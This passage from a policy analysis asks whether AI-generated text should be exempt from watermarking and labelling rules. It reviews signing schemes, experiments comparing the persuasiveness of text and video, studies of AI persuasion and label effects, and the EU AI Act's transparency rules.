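Another approach is to sign authentic human work and leave AI text unmarked. A camera can sign the photos it takes, but a word processor cannot detect whether a person is composing a sentence or copying it from a chatbot. A signature on an essay shows who vouches for it, but not who wrote it. Software could record every keystroke as evidence of drafting, but that would be intrusive, and a cheat could still retype a chatbot's answer.

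Signing would also be a burden for many writers. To sign in their own name, they would need to keep a private key safe and get a certificate from an authority that had verified their identity. NIST expected many people to find this challenging and did not know how much of a barrier the cost of certificates would be. An employer could manage keys for its staff, but a freelance journalist would have to manage their own key or trust someone else with it.

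C2PA's main standard is not designed to identify creators. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed identified people from the information about assertions and introduced a trust list intended for hardware and software. In a presentation that August, C2PA (2024) listed creators' identity among the extensions to its core specification.

If signing became common, readers might start to distrust unsigned text. NIST notes that where people expect provenance data, its absence could become a signal. That distrust would be unfair to writers who cannot afford a certificate and to whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous.

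Signing is more useful for institutions. If a bank signs its notices, customers can reject a forgery whether a person or a machine wrote it. A law could encourage signing as a defence against impersonation, but readers still could not tell which texts are AI-generated, because the bank could also sign a notice that a chatbot drafted.

### What the Brookings and NIST analyses recommend

Srinivasan and NIST found text harder to mark than images, but some of their technical findings are now out of date. Srinivasan treated text watermarking as a promising area of research, and major providers have since adopted it. NIST listed only images, audio and video as supported by C2PA, although C2PA had already updated its guidance on PDFs in April 2023.

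Neither analysis recommends separate legal treatment for text. Srinivasan noted that the White House commitments appeared to exclude language models, but he did not endorse the exclusion. He suggested exceptions based on how people use a model, such as for academic research, rather than on the medium. He also proposed that a trusted organisation set watermarking standards and keep a register of watermarked models, and he did not limit this proposal to images or audio.

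NIST's report called for research into whether metadata for text could be stored in a repository and retrieved using a hash of the words. Its findings support different technical requirements for text, but the report left regulation largely out of scope and did not consider whether the law should exempt text.

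## Does AI-generated text deceive less than images and audio?

Even if text can carry a reliable mark, legislators might exempt it because they think it does less harm. The argument has three steps:

1. People take a photo or recording as evidence that something happened.
2. They take a written claim as somebody's word, which they know may be false.
3. Unmarked AI-generated text therefore misleads people less than unmarked fake photos and recordings.

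The total harm from fakes depends on how many there are as well as how convincing each one is. A fake article may be less convincing than a fake video, but if there are a thousand times as many articles, they may still do more harm in total. One person with a chatbot can write hundreds of product reviews in different voices, correspond with many fraud victims at once, or fill a comment section with apparent strangers who all agree.

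California's legislators never set out the low-risk argument in full, but their committees treat recordings as powerful evidence, which is close to the argument's first step. In its 2026 analysis of SB 1000, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a fake recording from Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. It also describes fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students that circulated at a California middle school.

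The Slovak recording fits the argument well, because voters who would have ignored a written rumour heard what sounded like the candidate's own voice. The candidate lost, but that does not prove the recording was the cause. The school case fits badly, because students who pass around a fake nude of a classmate may know it is fake, and she is humiliated either way. Her humiliation is a good reason to ban such images, but a label would hardly help her.

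### Do recordings have a special standing?

The philosopher Regina Rini calls recordings "epistemic backstops" to testimony, meaning that people can use them to check what others say. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disagrees. He argues that recordings have no special role in supporting testimony in general, and that a deepfake does not override all the other evidence people have.

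Rini gets some support from research on the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a real scandal as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that people found such denials less believable when the scandal was shown on video than when it was reported in writing. So people gave recordings more weight than text, at least at that time.

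But some writing also serves as evidence. People rely on contracts, bank letters and leaked memos much as they rely on recordings, so the second step of the argument is too broad and holds better for articles and comments than for documents. Still, AI has made less difference to forging documents than to forging recordings, because anyone with a word processor could forge a memo long before chatbots, while cloning a politician's voice used to be difficult.

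### Experiments that compare media

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans, using 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing. They believed more strongly that the events had really happened when they watched the video than when they read the transcript, by 0.26 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.28 in the other. That difference would move someone from the middle of the text group to about its 60th percentile.

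The effect on opinions was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, which would move the same person only to the 53rd or 54th percentile. Reading the transcript instead of seeing nothing had a similar effect, at 0.07 and 0.14. People are thus more likely to believe that a senator called for free college if they watch a video of it than if they read a transcript, but the video is only slightly better at persuading them to support free college.

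*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, tested an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a recent presidential candidate. In autumn 2020, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people saw the story in a mock news feed. It deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024).

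Video probably had no advantage here partly because the deepfakes had visible flaws, which offset the credibility people normally give to video. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) asked 501 people to judge whether speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden were real. Half were fabricated, so guessing would have scored 50%. Participants were right 57% of the time with transcripts, 81% with audio and 86% with video and sound. They evidently relied on how the speakers looked and sounded, which a transcript does not show.

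Text was therefore harder to judge than video, but the difference depends on how good the fakes are. In a later experiment, Groh and colleagues found that people spotted 83% of deepfakes voiced by an actor but only 72% of those with synthetic speech made by the best software of 2023. If a cloned voice has no audible flaws, a listener can judge only the words, and may also trust the recording more than a transcript. The 2020 tie between video and text may therefore understate the danger of a good deepfake today.

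The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based scientific consortium, combined 60 results from 24 publications with 33,801 participants in total. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), which summarises the analysis, more recent studies find AI-generated text more credible, while scepticism towards deepfakes and other visual misinformation has grown. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), both scientists at the panel, conclude that text is the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI.

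That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The claims and the models changed between studies from different years, so a trend across them is weaker evidence than a test of one claim in several media. Their own opening example is a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, which a former French ambassador to Israel shared in March 2026. Scepticism can also lead people to reject real footage. When Barari and colleagues showed people genuine leaked footage of Barack Obama, only 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic, compared with 50% of Republicans.

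In a more recent comparison, whether the medium affected credibility depended on the story. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans mock news articles containing text, an AI-generated picture or real video taken out of context. For a false claim about the missing airliner MH370, the medium made no difference to credibility. For an invented peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, the video was more credible than text. The video footage was real, however, so no AI labeling law would have required a mark on it.

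In these experiments, video was sometimes more convincing than text as proof that an event took place, but only slightly better at changing opinions. The experiments give little reason to treat an AI-generated still image as more deceptive than an article.

### Persuasion at scale

Large experiments show that AI-written text can change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. Reading a 200-word message from one of OpenAI's models shifted opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive. A month later, more than a third of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

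The results give less support to the fear of tailored messages. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to made them more persuasive by less than half a point on average. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked better, but the prompts and training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Its advantage came from quantity. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the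 AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

This supports the worry about bulk, but it does not show that text is more dangerous than video, because neither study compared the two. The researchers also recruited people to hold these conversations, while a propagandist has to find an audience, and video may be better at that. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that people scrolling through a feed may be more likely to stop for a video.

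Two influence campaigns show how much distribution matters. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

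Posting many comments achieved little, while text was more effective when it appeared under a journalist's name or looked like a secret document. This is evidence against the assumption that volume alone makes text dangerous, although two campaigns that OpenAI caught are not a representative sample.

Nobody has measured the total harm from each medium, and surveys are a poor substitute. After the 2024 European elections, Farooq, van Hoof and de Vreese surveyed 2,894 people in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. Respondents said they often encountered AI-generated text but were especially worried about AI video. Readers often cannot tell whether AI wrote a text, so these reports are not reliable counts. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from video at 6.19 out of 7 and the threat from text at 5.57. Text had the lowest rating, but the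 gap is too small to suggest that experts consider it harmless. For health misinformation, the survey found no clear difference between media.

### Whether a label helps

A visible label does not seem to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on opinions, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share.

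*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling news headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in both true and false ones. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false", and it arose because participants assumed AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

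These findings differ partly because readers can judge the reasons in an argument but have to trust the source of a headline. The meta-analysis also found that the effects of labels varied widely. Commercial disclosures show a similar weakness. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot that promoted certain products got 61.2% of people to choose one. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 55.5% still did.

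Labels on video have limits too. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that a deepfake influenced even viewers who believed a warning that it was fake. The weakness of labels therefore does not justify exempting only text.

The effect on unlabeled content is less certain. Senator Becker's argument that people will assume it is authentic is plausible, and research on fact-checking offers indirect support. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without them. The support is indirect because those warnings marked headlines as false, not as written by AI.

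A label can be useful even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion. A sound argument for a policy is just as sound if a machine wrote it, so readers who remain persuaded after seeing the label have not made a mistake. But the value of fifty restaurant reviews depends on fifty people having eaten there. None of these experiments tested that kind of deception, where knowing the origin matters most. Fraudsters will not label their own reviews, so exposing them depends on hidden marks or other detection methods.

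### What marking costs writers

Marking text also has drawbacks for honest writers, who often mix their own sentences with a chatbot's. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) treats mixed content as synthetic if AI has done more than standard editing, for example by rewriting a text and changing its style, structure and meaning. A watermark that only signals AI involvement does not show whether the writer supplied the ideas. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that many readers would assume the writer did not.

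OpenAI's 2024 concern about stigma for people writing in a second language is therefore reasonable. The EU's rules also treat these writers unevenly. If a Polish engineer writes a report in Polish and has AI translate it, the English text is unmarked. If she drafts it in awkward English and has AI rewrite it thoroughly, the result needs a hidden mark, even though both reports contain her own ideas.

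Even a 1% false positive rate in detecting AI text would expose many people who wrote every word themselves to false accusations. Exempting text from marking would not protect them, because a suspicious teacher could still use a detector that guesses from style. Forbidding schools and employers from punishing anyone on a detector's result alone would do more good. Visible labels do not create this risk, because the person who adds the label knows whether AI wrote the text.

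### How EU law grades text by risk

The EU's AI Act defines a "deep fake" as image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition excludes text, so a forged email in a company director's name cannot be a deepfake, even though a cloned voice message from the director can be.

Article 50(4) requires a visible label on text only if a deployer publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health and consumer safety. The deployer can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The table shows how this rule combines with the hidden mark.

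| Content | Visible label from deployer | Hidden mark from provider |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake image, audio or video | Yes, with lighter rules for art and satire | Yes |
| Unreviewed AI article about a town council decision | Yes | Yes |
| The same article after editorial review | No | Yes |
| Private email, novel or ordinary product description | No | Yes |
| AI translation of a human-written text | Apparently, if published on a public matter without review | No |
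| Source code, single words and image captions | No | No |

Under the Commission's standard for review, the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spell-check or quick approval is not enough. The publisher must name whoever is responsible and give contact details. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies.

This exemption fits the evidence, because readers tend to assume that nobody supervised text with an AI label, and that would be wrong for an article an editor had checked. But the exemption depends on honest and competent editors. The Iranian campaign got its articles into real outlets under invented names, and an outlet that checked such an article without discovering the deception could publish it without a label.

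The public-interest test is harder to defend as a measure of risk. It covers articles on politics and health but would not cover a fraudster's private messages or most fake restaurant reviews. This gap matters less than it seems, because a visible-label duty would not stop criminals. Chatbots come under a different rule, Article 50(1), which requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. This safeguard is sensible because conversation was more persuasive than a single message.

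The Commission's exclusions from hidden marking are uneven:

- **Source code.** The Commission excludes code because it is meant for a computer to interpret or run, not for people to read as information. The exclusion extends to comments that form an integral part of the code. This is reasonable, since a program seldom deceives anyone about who wrote it, and code is hard to watermark.
- **Short outputs.** The Commission excludes single words, captions and interface labels under a general rule for content that is unrelated to preventing deception and that people are not meant to perceive, interpret or act on. This is a poor reason for captions, because people do read them, and a false caption can turn real footage into disinformation. The better reason is technical: a caption is too short for a reliable watermark.
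- **Translations.** The Commission lists these among standard edits and minor alterations, which leave the meaning of the original substantially unchanged. That suits a reader who wants to know where the ideas came from. But translation also lets a foreign influence campaign pass as local, so the reason is weaker for propaganda than for the engineer's report.
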